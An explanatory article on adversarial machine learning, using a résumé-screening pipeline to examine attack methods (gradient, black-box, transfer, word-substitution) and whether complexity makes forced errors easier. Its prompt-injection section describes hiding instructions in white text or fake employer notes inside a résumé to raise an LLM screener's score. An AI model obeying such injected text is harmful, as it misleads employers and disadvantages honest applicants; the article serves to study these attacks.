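# Adversarial manipulation of automated decisions, and whether complexity makes it easier

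## What a forced error is, and what "more complex" can mean

Adversarial manipulation of automated decisions means shaping a program's input so that it makes a wrong decision in someone's favour. Spammers do this to email filters, and malware writers do it to virus scanners. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks on software that has learned from data. People inside and outside the field often assume that the problem grows as systems become more complex. Testing that assumption against evidence first requires defining what counts as a forced error and what "complex" means.

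A hiring system might have four stages. A parser extracts plain text from each résumé file, and a model scores the text from 0 to 100. A rule passes every score of 70 or more, and a recruiter reads the résumés that pass and decides whom to interview. The whole chain from raw file to invitation, including the recruiter, is a *decision pipeline*. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that it is odd for the screener to assess a person using a document that person supplied. Recruiters have always been in this position, but the model can go wrong in ways that no recruiter would.

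A *forced error* is a wrong decision that someone caused on purpose by shaping the input. For example, a supermarket cashier with no training for the post arranges his file so that the model gives him 90. The pipeline will also make ordinary errors without any help. A two-column layout may scramble the parser's output, so that a nurse with ten years on the wards appears to have no experience, scores 40 and never reaches the recruiter. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction. It uses "integrity violation" for deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended task in the attacker's favour, and it leaves plain inaccuracy out of scope.

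Calling a decision wrong requires a standard, and in hiring the standard is often a matter of opinion. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), a case study of language models as screeners, avoids this problem by inventing the candidates: a computational linguist with a doctorate who fits the job best, a qualified but weaker rival, and a cashier with a business degree who fits worst. Any ranking with the cashier on top is an error, and if it appears only when his file contains the manipulation, the manipulation is clearly the cause. Real applications are harder to judge. An applicant who truthfully rewrites a résumé to match the job advertisement has helped the model reach a right answer. Someone who invents a degree has forced an error, but he would have fooled a human reader too, so his success tells us little about the model. Researchers mostly study the case in between, the *adversarial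 example*, which is an altered input that the model gets wrong even though its true label or meaning has not changed.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

Suppose the employer tries the model on a thousand past résumés and finds that it agrees with expert recruiters 98 per cent of the time. That figure estimates how the model will do on more résumés of the same kind, which an attacker has no obligation to send. Write $f(x)$ for the decision on input $x$, $y$ for the right decision, $d(x,x')$ for the size of a change from $x$ to $x'$, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change the attacker can make. The test estimates the first of these two quantities, and the attacker cares about the second:

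$$\Pr[f(x)\neq y] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[\,f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\,]$$

The second can never be smaller than the first, since the attacker may leave the input alone, but it can be far larger. Suppose an unqualified applicant could word his résumé in a thousand equally truthful ways, and the model wrongly passes each version with a probability of 1 in 500, independently of the rest. The model is right 99.8 per cent of the time on a version picked at random, but the chance that it passes at least one version is $1-0.998^{1000}$, or about 86 per cent. This example assumes independence for simplicity, but real errors cluster, so one applicant may have dozens of versions that pass and another none. The applicant still has to find a version that passes, though an attacker who can compute how the score responds to each small change need not try all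 thousand.

Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, a graph they call a security evaluation curve. In their hypothetical example, the classifier that is more accurate on untouched inputs loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, and ends up less accurate than the other. An employer who compared two such résumé screeners only on ordinary résumés would choose the one that does worse under strong attack.

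### The threat model

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the wrong decision the attacker wanted. It means little without a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

The cashier wants his own file to pass, which Biggio and Roli would call a specific attack. In a generic attack, any wrong answer counts as success. The two are the same when the only outcomes are pass and reject, but they differ for a model that sorts applicants into thirty job families. An attack that gets an applicant into a chosen wrong family also meets the generic goal, but an attack can meet the generic goal without producing the chosen family.

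An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where he knows it completely, to black-box, where he has only its outputs or a similar model to work with. White-box assumptions are rarely realistic, but NIST justifies them as a way to measure the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks in total ignorance. Their example is a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. Padding the program with code that never executes does not change the verdict, so the attacker has to know at least what kind of evidence the detector uses. Similarly, a new typeface does nothing for an applicant if the parser discards typefaces. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes what looks like the realistic case for hiring. The applicant knows that employers screen by machine, but he knows nothing about the particular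 system and cannot query it. He does have full control over his own PDF.

Access covers how many attempts the attacker gets and what the system returns. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) noted that even a bare "Request denied" helps an attacker map which inputs a system accepts. An attacker who doesn't know how the system draws its boundary may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but if he knows the learning algorithm, a few well-chosen probes can be enough. Someone who can run a commercial screener on test files all night is therefore better placed than an applicant who waits six weeks for a form letter from the same screener. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, said in a public note in March 2020 that attacking neural networks likewise takes less effort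 with more access. In the cases it knew of, the effort ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

The *perturbation budget*, written $\varepsilon$ in the formula above, is the limit on how much the attacker may change. For a photograph, it might be a maximum shift in the value of each pixel. Résumés have no comparable measure, so the working limit is usually how much can change without the recruiter at the end of the chain noticing. Without any limit, a cashier could replace his file with the linguist's and pass any screener without the screener being wrong. A real attacker has every reason to use the whole budget to get a wrong answer with high model confidence, and Biggio and Roli warn against the common misreading that an attack should make the *smallest* change that works.

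A system's *attack surface* is all the places where an attacker can influence its decision. A forced error comes from manipulation at the moment of decision. Corrupting the examples a model learns from is a separate attack, called poisoning.

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on spam filtering. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while leaving the message readable. NIST traces the idea back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks by three criteria: whether the attacker tampers with training or only probes the finished system, whether he targets one particular input or any input, and whether he wants to get something past the system or make it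 unusable. Biggio and colleagues then based attacks on gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes. They used gradients first for poisoning, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), and a year later to evade trained classifiers, including neural networks. Deep networks became the main focus from 2014, partly by accident. While studying what image networks had learned, Szegedy and colleagues found that almost imperceptible changes to an image could change its label. They had expected this to take a visible change to the object or its background.

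### The claim and its origins

The security maxim "The worst enemy of security is complexity" comes from Schneier (1999), in a magazine column titled *A Plea for Simplicity*. Users can check that a feature works by using it, but successful use can't show that a system is secure, because security means that certain things don't happen. Only analysis can show that, and it gets harder with every added option, function, interface and interaction. More flaws therefore survive in complex systems, and Schneier predicted that security would get worse as systems grew. This is mainly an argument about what defenders can understand. Schneier and Vance (2025), in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, restated the principle as two claims, that complex systems are harder to secure and that they are easier to attack. The first can be true without the second, since complexity that confuses the defender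 may also confuse the attacker. Rates of forced error are much more relevant to the second claim than to the first.

Other writers have applied the maxim to machine learning. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter in a handbook on high-risk applications, opens by inferring that if Schneier is right, "unduly complex machine learning systems are innately insecure". The word "unduly" makes that claim hard to refute. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), both then at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, make a military version of the argument in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*. They hold that "new vulnerabilities are certain to emerge" as machine learning takes over more tasks, and they imagine a tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire and directs the guns at its own side. Their claim is partly about the number of systems.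 An army with twice as many learned systems may well have twice as many weak points without any single decision becoming easier to corrupt.

The inference from Schneier has a gap. The flaws he had in mind are bugs, places where software departs from what its makers intended, and complexity makes those harder to find, but a forced error doesn't need a bug. Waltzman and Szayna themselves stress that a conventional breach involves getting around a system's defences, whereas an attacker can deceive a learned system merely by showing it something. In one experiment they mention, rotating a revolver in a scene was enough for a vision system to take it for a mousetrap, though every line of code may have run as written. CERT/CC goes further and attributes the weakness to the training method, gradient descent, saying that neural networks trained this way are open to manipulation, without mentioning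 their size. If that is right, added complexity cannot make a safe network vulnerable, because no network trained this way is safe to begin with. It can still change how much effort an attack takes and how often it succeeds within a given budget, and experiments can measure both.

The maxim has had at least one large test in conventional security. Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* reports research by Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im on 445 American multihospital groups between 2009 and 2017. The most complex groups, those with the greatest variety of referrals between their hospitals, were 29 per cent more likely than average to suffer a data breach. That supports Schneier, but the researchers also estimated that adding a central data platform to the existing systems would cut breaches by up to 47 per cent in the most complicated case. They explain this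 by distinguishing *complicated* systems, whose many parts exchange information in structured ways, from *complex* ones, whose parts exchange it ad hoc. Hospital breaches are not forced errors, and the percentages don't transfer to résumé screeners, but an extra part might make a screener safer too.

### Four quantities behind one word

A decision pipeline can become "more complex" through an increase in any of at least four properties, and an engineer can change each one while barely changing the others.

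"More complex" can mean that a model has more **input features**, the separate values it takes in. An applicant can adjust eight things if a screener scores eight fields on a form, but can adjust every word if it scores the full text. A colour photograph of modest size contains more than a hundred thousand pixel values. Changes too small to matter individually may add up across many features.

**Model capacity** is how complicated a function the model can represent, and researchers usually approximate it by counting parameters or layers. Early researchers disagreed about whether it helps attackers. Barreno and colleagues proposed regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions during training, which smooths the result, "removing complexity that an adversary might exploit". They offered this as a speculative defence against tampering with training data, so it has little bearing on attacks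 on a finished model. Others hoped that complexity would protect a model. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear model, and their most aggressive method got only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files past it. They guessed that the model's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reject that guess. They argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one, and that an attack that followed the gradient did work on nonlinear models. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable. A complicated model can therefore look robust because nobody has yet attacked it properly, and any comparison between small and large models has the same problem.

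One measure of complexity is the **number of components or steps**. The hiring pipeline has four, and the employer could add a second model that checks the first one's scores. A new component may give the attacker another thing to break or another thing to get past, and the number of components doesn't show which.

The last kind of complexity is the **number of channels an outsider can write to**. The basic pipeline has one, the résumé file. If the model also reads the applicant's portfolio site, a public profile and letters of reference, it has four, and people other than the applicant control some of them. NIST uses the term "resource control" for an attacker's ability to alter documents or web pages that a generative model takes in while it runs. Language models make each such channel more dangerous because they receive data and instructions in the same stream of text. This allows *prompt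 injection*, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads in order to steer what it does. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data.

Schneier's list of options, functions, interfaces and interactions is about components and channels, not parameter counts, so quoting him against a large neural network stretches his maxim to cover capacity. In the hiring pipeline, replacing the model with one ten times the size raises capacity and need not change anything else. Hiring a second recruiter adds a component that no applicant can write to directly, and letting the existing model follow portfolio links adds a channel. If the employer made all three changes at once and then found more unqualified people on the shortlist, the employer could not tell from the shortlist alone which change was responsible.

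## How an attacker finds an input that changes the decision

An attacker who wants a particular wrong decision has a search problem. He could submit many versions of his input, and he needs one that fools the model without changing more than he can afford to change. Researchers usually write this as an optimisation problem. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the version that Szegedy and colleagues used on image networks, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label:

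$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=t$$

Here $C(x')$ is the label the network gives, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and the quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so an attacker watching only the label can't tell whether he is getting closer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used the *loss* $L$, which measures how far the network's output is from a given label and changes gradually. They minimised $c\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+L(x',t)$, where $c$ sets how much weight to give to staying close to the original, and varied $c$ to find the closest image that still fooled the network.

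Many later attacks instead fix the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and look for the change within it that most increases the loss on the *correct* label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe most earlier attacks as attempts to solve this same maximisation problem.

### Many small changes to a linear score

The problem has an exact solution when the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $w\cdot x$. Suppose the attacker wants a higher score and can move every feature by at most $\varepsilon$. He raises each feature that has a positive weight and lowers each one that has a negative weight. No move cancels another, and the score rises by

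$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If every weight has size 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, each feature contributes 0.005, so the score moves by 0.5 with 100 features and by 5 with 1,000. If a coin toss instead decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.05, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.05 with 100 features and 0.16 with 1,000, because it grows only with the square root of the number of features.

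An applicant who is one point short of passing can't get through the 100-feature model within that budget. Against the 1,000-feature model, he can coordinate many small changes to raise his score by five times what he needs, although no single feature moves any further than before. Random noise would get him through only if its effect on the score were more than six standard deviations above average.

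Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), when the common view was that deep networks were vulnerable because they were extremely nonlinear. They tested it on logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. The model was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary images and 99 per cent on attacked ones, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is a big change to a pixel, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. So even one of the simplest kinds of classifier can fail nearly every time under attack.

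The jump from 0.5 to 5 depends on the weights staying at 0.1 as the number of features grows. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a case in which each feature carries a weaker signal as more are added. The smallest change that fools the linear classifier, measured by its overall length, is then 0.1 however many features there are. But the classifier can withstand more random noise as features are added, and at 2,500 features it withstands noise at least 15 times the size of the smallest working attack. In this case, extra features don't make the attack easier, but they make the model look much more robust than it is if it is tested only with random noise.

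### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but the gradient of its loss, $\nabla_x L$, does a similar job near a given input. It lists how fast the loss rises as each feature rises. Training also uses gradients: it holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data to raise it. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the gradient as if it were the weights of a linear model and takes a single step:

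$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The parameters are $\theta$ and the correct label is $y$. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each slope, so every feature with a nonzero slope moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, computes all the slopes at once, so the attack takes very little computation. In one demonstration, a step of 0.007 per pixel value changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave to a photograph. That step is about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

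The attack works even though the theory behind it, which treats the network as one linear function around the image, is inaccurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined straight lines from images to their adversarial versions, in networks built from many linear pieces. These lines crossed many pieces rather than staying within one, and typically crossed more than lines in random directions did, so the slope at the starting point is an unreliable guide to the slope further along.

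*Projected gradient descent* deals with this by taking small steps and measuring the slope again after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any feature that exceeds the budget back to its limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, so that repeated runs follow different paths. A few steps may be enough. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) reports that three steps of a version without the random start could cut the accuracy of leading image classifiers to about 2 per cent.

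Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They allowed that rare, worse inputs might exist that such attacks wouldn't find. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined parts of well-known attacks into 576 attacks, and found that the attacks' ranking depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the model had been adversarially trained. A model that withstands one attack may therefore fail against another, as Šrndić and Laskov's detector of malicious PDFs did.

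Gradient attacks need white-box access and assume that the attacker can set each feature freely. This is roughly true of the pixels in an image file. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025) describes a network intrusion detector for which it isn't true. The detector scores 78 features of a traffic flow. An intruder who alters them has to respect network protocols and timing, and the traffic still has to do its malicious work. The intruder also sends packets rather than feature values, so he must find real traffic that produces the values he wants.

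Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much a similar restriction helps the defender. If the attacker can search only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$, the smallest change that alters the decision grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, provided the boundary between decisions is fairly flat. An attacker confined to one per cent of the directions therefore needs a change about ten times as large, which may still be hard to see in a photograph. The directions that protocol rules leave open to an intruder aren't random, so the formula is only a rough guide to intrusions.

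### Attacking without the parameters

An attacker who can submit inputs and see the resulting scores can estimate how much each part of the input affects the score by changing it, resubmitting the input and noting the difference. Testing one pixel at a time would take far too long on a photograph, so practical attacks change many pixels together or search a smaller set of patterns. *BO-DBA* (2021) cites two score-based attacks that needed fewer than a thousand queries to fool a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

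An attacker who sees only the final decision faces the same difficulty as before, because labels flip suddenly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which gets around this by starting with a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong. The attack makes small random changes that tend to bring the input closer to the original, and keeps a change only if the model still gets the input wrong. The input moves along the boundary between the two decisions until it differs very little from the original. The alterations it found were about as small as those from gradient attacks, but it could take millions of queries.

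Later work has cut that number sharply. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) limited itself to fewer than 1,000 queries by searching only a small family of patterns. Earlier attacks compared two directions by locating the exact distance to the boundary along each, which takes a series of queries. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries by trying both directions at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, that direction is better.

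*Transfer* attacks need no queries to the target. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, runs a gradient attack on it and submits the result to the real system. *Back in Black* (2021) notes that the attacker is usually assumed to have access to the training data. The method works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images with a deep network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to both models having learned roughly the weights that any linear classifier would learn from those data.

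An attack is less effective when it is made on one model and used on another. One network in the same paper misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images made by attacking it directly, but only 40.9 per cent of the images made by attacking a second, adversarially trained network. Keeping a model secret therefore lowers the attacker's success rate, but in that experiment about two in five attacks would still have succeeded.

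### Changing words

A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.05, so an attack on text has to choose among separate alternatives. The number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of words changed. If a résumé has 400 words and each has five acceptable substitutes, there are 2,000 ways to change one word, about two million ways to change two, and $6^{400}$ versions altogether.

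Against a linear filter, like those in the early spam attacks, the attacker can choose the best substitute for each word separately, so 2,000 comparisons are enough to find the best version. In a language model, the effect of one word depends on the words around it, and the best pair of changes may include neither of the best single ones. A common shortcut is greedy search, which tests each substitution on its own, keeps the best one and repeats. Ten rounds take about 20,000 queries and may still miss the best combination. In this respect, a more complicated model makes the attacker's work harder.

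White-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters, makes the search much shorter. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. A single pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible substitution, so the attacker can test only the most promising ones. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. An attacker without the parameters can make more queries instead, or run the search on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the target. In either case, the attacker must also check that the meaning is preserved, which can't be done by limiting the size of the change, as is done with pixels in an image. For example, changing "worked in a team" to "led a team" might raise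 the score, but it would make the text false.

### Why random testing misses these inputs

An employer who tests a screener by making small random changes to its inputs could be falsely reassured when the decisions hold. In the linear example with 1,000 features, coordinated changes moved the score about 32 times as far as random ones, which is roughly the square root of the number of features. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same square-root gap holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers, again if the boundary is flat enough.

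Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, worked out how seldom a random test would find anything. They take an input with $n$ features that lies at a distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary, so that an attacker needs a change of length $\varepsilon$. The tester draws random changes of length up to $\delta$. The chance that any one of them crosses the boundary is at most

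$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

If a tester tries random changes up to five times as large as the change an attacker needs, at most 6.5 per cent of them cross the boundary when the input has 100 features, and fewer than one in a billion do when it has 1,000. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so nearly all of a random change runs along the boundary rather than towards it.

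They then tried this on real networks, each trained to distinguish two categories of small colour photograph, such as aeroplanes and cats. Across pairs of categories, the networks classified a median of about 96 per cent of test images correctly, and a simple gradient attack flipped a median of about 90 per cent of those. For each image the attack flipped, the researchers tried 2,000 random changes of up to five times the attack's size. Typically, only 2.57 per cent of these images changed label even once. At ten times the attack's size, the figure rose to about 41 per cent. It was only 2.5 per cent for a standard ImageNet network, whose inputs have about 50 times as many values.

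These failure rates are low, but the rate for the small photographs is still far above the formula's prediction. With 3,072 features and changes five times the attack's size, the formula gives a probability of effectively zero. It assumes a flat boundary, and real boundaries aren't flat. The researchers also tried only one attack direction per image, so the nearest boundary may have been closer than they measured. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why random tests fail than for predicting how often they do.

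Adding random noise during training also hardly reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack in Sutton and colleagues' experiments, and large amounts of it lowered their accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that one network's error rate under attack was 86.2 per cent when trained with random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$, compared with 89.4 per cent without them. Sutton and colleagues also found a theoretical case in which random tests do reveal the weakness, where the two classes touch and typical inputs lie very close to the boundary. When the classes are somewhat separated, as most designers would want, random tests miss it.

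The result also limits what an attacker can achieve by luck. An applicant who rewords his file at random a thousand times will probably succeed if one version in 500 passes. He won't if passing versions are as rare as they are near a flat boundary in a thousand dimensions, though an attacker who knows the gradient still could.

### Prompt injection

All of these methods alter an input in a way meant to preserve its meaning, and they find the alteration by calculation or repeated trial. In prompt injection, the attacker writes new text for the model to read, often by hand.

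A screener built on a language model processes the employer's instructions and the résumé as one text. Its training has made it good at following instructions in text, but it has no reliable way to distinguish the employer's instructions from those in the résumé. The cashier can therefore add a sentence telling the screener to rate him as outstanding. If the model follows that instruction, his score goes up although his qualifications haven't changed. He can print the sentence in white on a white page, where the recruiter won't notice it but many parsers will still extract it.

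The added text can be a false claim instead of a command. For example, it could be a line formatted like a note from the employer's own records, stating that an earlier check had confirmed the candidate's doctorate. A model that ignores every command in a résumé might still count this as evidence. An invented degree might fool a recruiter, but this note wouldn't, because the recruiter would see that it was part of the applicant's own file. The model may have to judge the note's source from its wording and layout alone.

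To attack a language model by adding text to a file, the attacker only has to guess that a model will read the file and roughly what its task will be. He is limited by whether a person or a filter notices the added text. The budget $\varepsilon$ doesn't describe this limit well, because even one extra sentence is a large change when counted in characters.

The comparison with SQL injection doesn't extend to the fix. A programmer can send a database its commands and values separately, so the database treats whatever a user types only as a value. Developers can put markers around the résumé and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data, but the model still has to interpret the markers and that instruction along with everything else it reads. It may nearly always treat the résumé as data, but that is a weaker guarantee than the database offers.

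An attacker can still use optimisation, for example by testing phrasings on a substitute model or running a word search to find a more effective one. But a plain sentence may work at the first attempt, and its success doesn't depend on thousands of tiny effects adding up. The way effects add up across features therefore has little bearing on prompt injection. The number of channels that carry outsiders' text to the model matters more, as does what the model does with an instruction in that text. A more capable model might be better at carrying out such an instruction and also better at recognising that it doesn't belong in a résumé.

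## What theory says about complexity in a single model

The main theorems about how an attacker can force errors in a single model concern small changes to an input, such as a photograph or a list of numbers, and have little bearing on injected text. Some imply that every classifier is vulnerable, whatever its size. Others imply that only a large model can resist attack, and a few suggest that extra layers or features do harm. These results don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about the data and vary different quantities.

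### Weakness that comes from the inputs

In their argument about linear models, Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the number of input features, not to capacity. They take the weights as given, so their argument doesn't explain why training would put weight on thousands of features that hardly matter.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, give one reason why extra features can make a classifier easier to attack. In their example, a few features separate the two classes and the rest are always zero, like the blank corner pixels of a scanned digit. Training starts from small random weights, and gradient descent corrects only those on the informative features, because the weights on the blank features have no effect on the loss. On ordinary inputs, the trained classifier makes no more mistakes than the best possible one. But an attacker who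 changes the blank features can exploit all their leftover weights at once, which leaves at least 95 per cent of inputs open to attack. The change needed in each blank feature shrinks with the square root of their number, so with a hundred times as many blank features, a tenth of the change is enough. A penalty on large weights would have shrunk the leftover ones towards zero during training, so the weakness in this example comes from the training method as well as the number of features.

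Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume nothing about the classifier and make an assumption about the data instead. They suppose that a smooth function generates each image from $k$ hidden factors, such as pose and lighting, which vary independently and follow a normal distribution. Smooth means here that changing the factors by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images that a change of length $\eta$ can push into another class is at least

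$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

A change of length $2L$ is therefore enough for 83 per cent of images, whichever classifier the defender uses. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality. Of all the ways to cut a normal distribution in half, a flat cut leaves the fewest points near the boundary, and even then most points lie within two standard deviations of it. The number of hidden factors, $k$, doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how large the change is relative to the image. If $L$ is 1 and a typical image has length $\sqrt{k}$, the change is 20 per cent of the image's length with 100 factors and 2 per cent with 10,000.

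The theorem also helps explain transfer. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of images, the guarantee for fooling both with one change is weaker by only $2\delta$. The theorem applies to the human visual system too, so if people resist small changes, natural images can't be smooth functions of very many factors.

Real networks are far easier to fool than this limit requires. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that no classifier could protect more than three quarters of the images against changes of 10 per cent of their length. Changes of 0.02 per cent were enough to alter an ordinary network's classification of a quarter of the images, and 0.2 per cent was enough for an adversarially trained one. The theorem doesn't explain this 50- to 500-fold gap, so something about the networks or their training must account for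 it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used similar geometry without hidden factors. In their simplest case, the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere, the chance that a random member is either already misclassified or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified point is at least

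$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Here $V$ is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread. With an even spread ($V=1$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 62 per cent in 100 dimensions and 99.6 per cent in 1,000. But if $V$ is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number in 1,000 dimensions and so guarantees nothing. Photographs of cats occupy a minute part of the space of possible images, so $V$ could be enormous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) similarly objects that such proofs rely on most points in a high-dimensional blob lying near its edge, and fail if natural examples lie deep inside. The guarantee is also weak when the limit is on the change to each pixel, the most common threat model for images. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the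 data, and not its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in particular patterns in the data. By a feature they mean any number that can be computed from the input. A feature $f$ is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and *robust* if it still does so after the attacker has done his worst:

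$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Ordinary training rewards a model only for using features that help it predict. If past hires happened to write "delivered" where other applicants wrote "did", the verb is a useful feature for a résumé screener, even though any applicant can switch to it.

To test whether image networks rely on such features, the researchers chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships. A new network trained only on this collection still classified the unaltered test pictures with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class, not just quirks of the first network.

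In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate both with and without attacks. When the researchers used an ordinary network to choose the patterns instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This supports the idea that the fragility comes partly from the data, but the experiment needed an adversarially trained network to identify the robust patterns. The researchers also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Their theory doesn't predict how a model's size affects its robustness, since a larger model has room for more fragile patterns and more robust ones.

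### Robustness that needs a more complex model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, notes that people seem to classify images robustly, which suggests that robust classifiers exist, and proposes that they may have to be more complicated than classifiers that are only accurate. The paper's first example shows that this can happen. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. One feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sum of 10,000 of them averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is correct nearly 98 per cent of the time.

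An attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 shifts that sum by 5,000, whereas random changes of up to 0.5 shift it by only about 29. A linear classifier that uses only one feature resists the attack, because the attacker can reduce a 1 to 0.5 but can't change its sign. However, it is right only 51 per cent of the time. Using more features raises accuracy but also gives the attacker more influence over the result, and Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can avoid this trade-off. A slightly more complicated classifier can, by rounding each feature to the nearer of $-1$ and $+1$ before adding them up, which undoes the attack completely.

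Rounding adds very little complexity, so Nakkiran gives a second example with a far larger gap between the accurate classifier and the robust one. The input is a long string of bits plus one extra number, either 0 or $\varepsilon$, that reveals the label. The label can also be computed from the string, but only in exponential time. An accurate classifier only has to read the extra number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the string. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. The examples prove that robustness *can* require more capacity, but leave open whether it does for photographs or résumés. Researchers have also proposed that robust classifiers need more training examples or more computation to learn, neither of which a larger model would provide by itself.

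Suggala and colleagues give a reason why capacity might help even without adversarial training. They count an altered input as an error only if a reference classifier, such as a person, would still give it the original label. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, because a model that matches the reference everywhere achieves both. Under the usual definition, they also do not conflict if the attacker cannot turn any input into another with a different right answer. A model with more capacity can get closer to the ideal classifier, so ordinary training might make it more robust as well as more accurate. This argument assumes that there is enough data to find the ideal classifier and that only one exists. The second assumption fails in the blank-pixel example, where many classifiers tie for the lowest error and gradient descent finds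 a fragile one.
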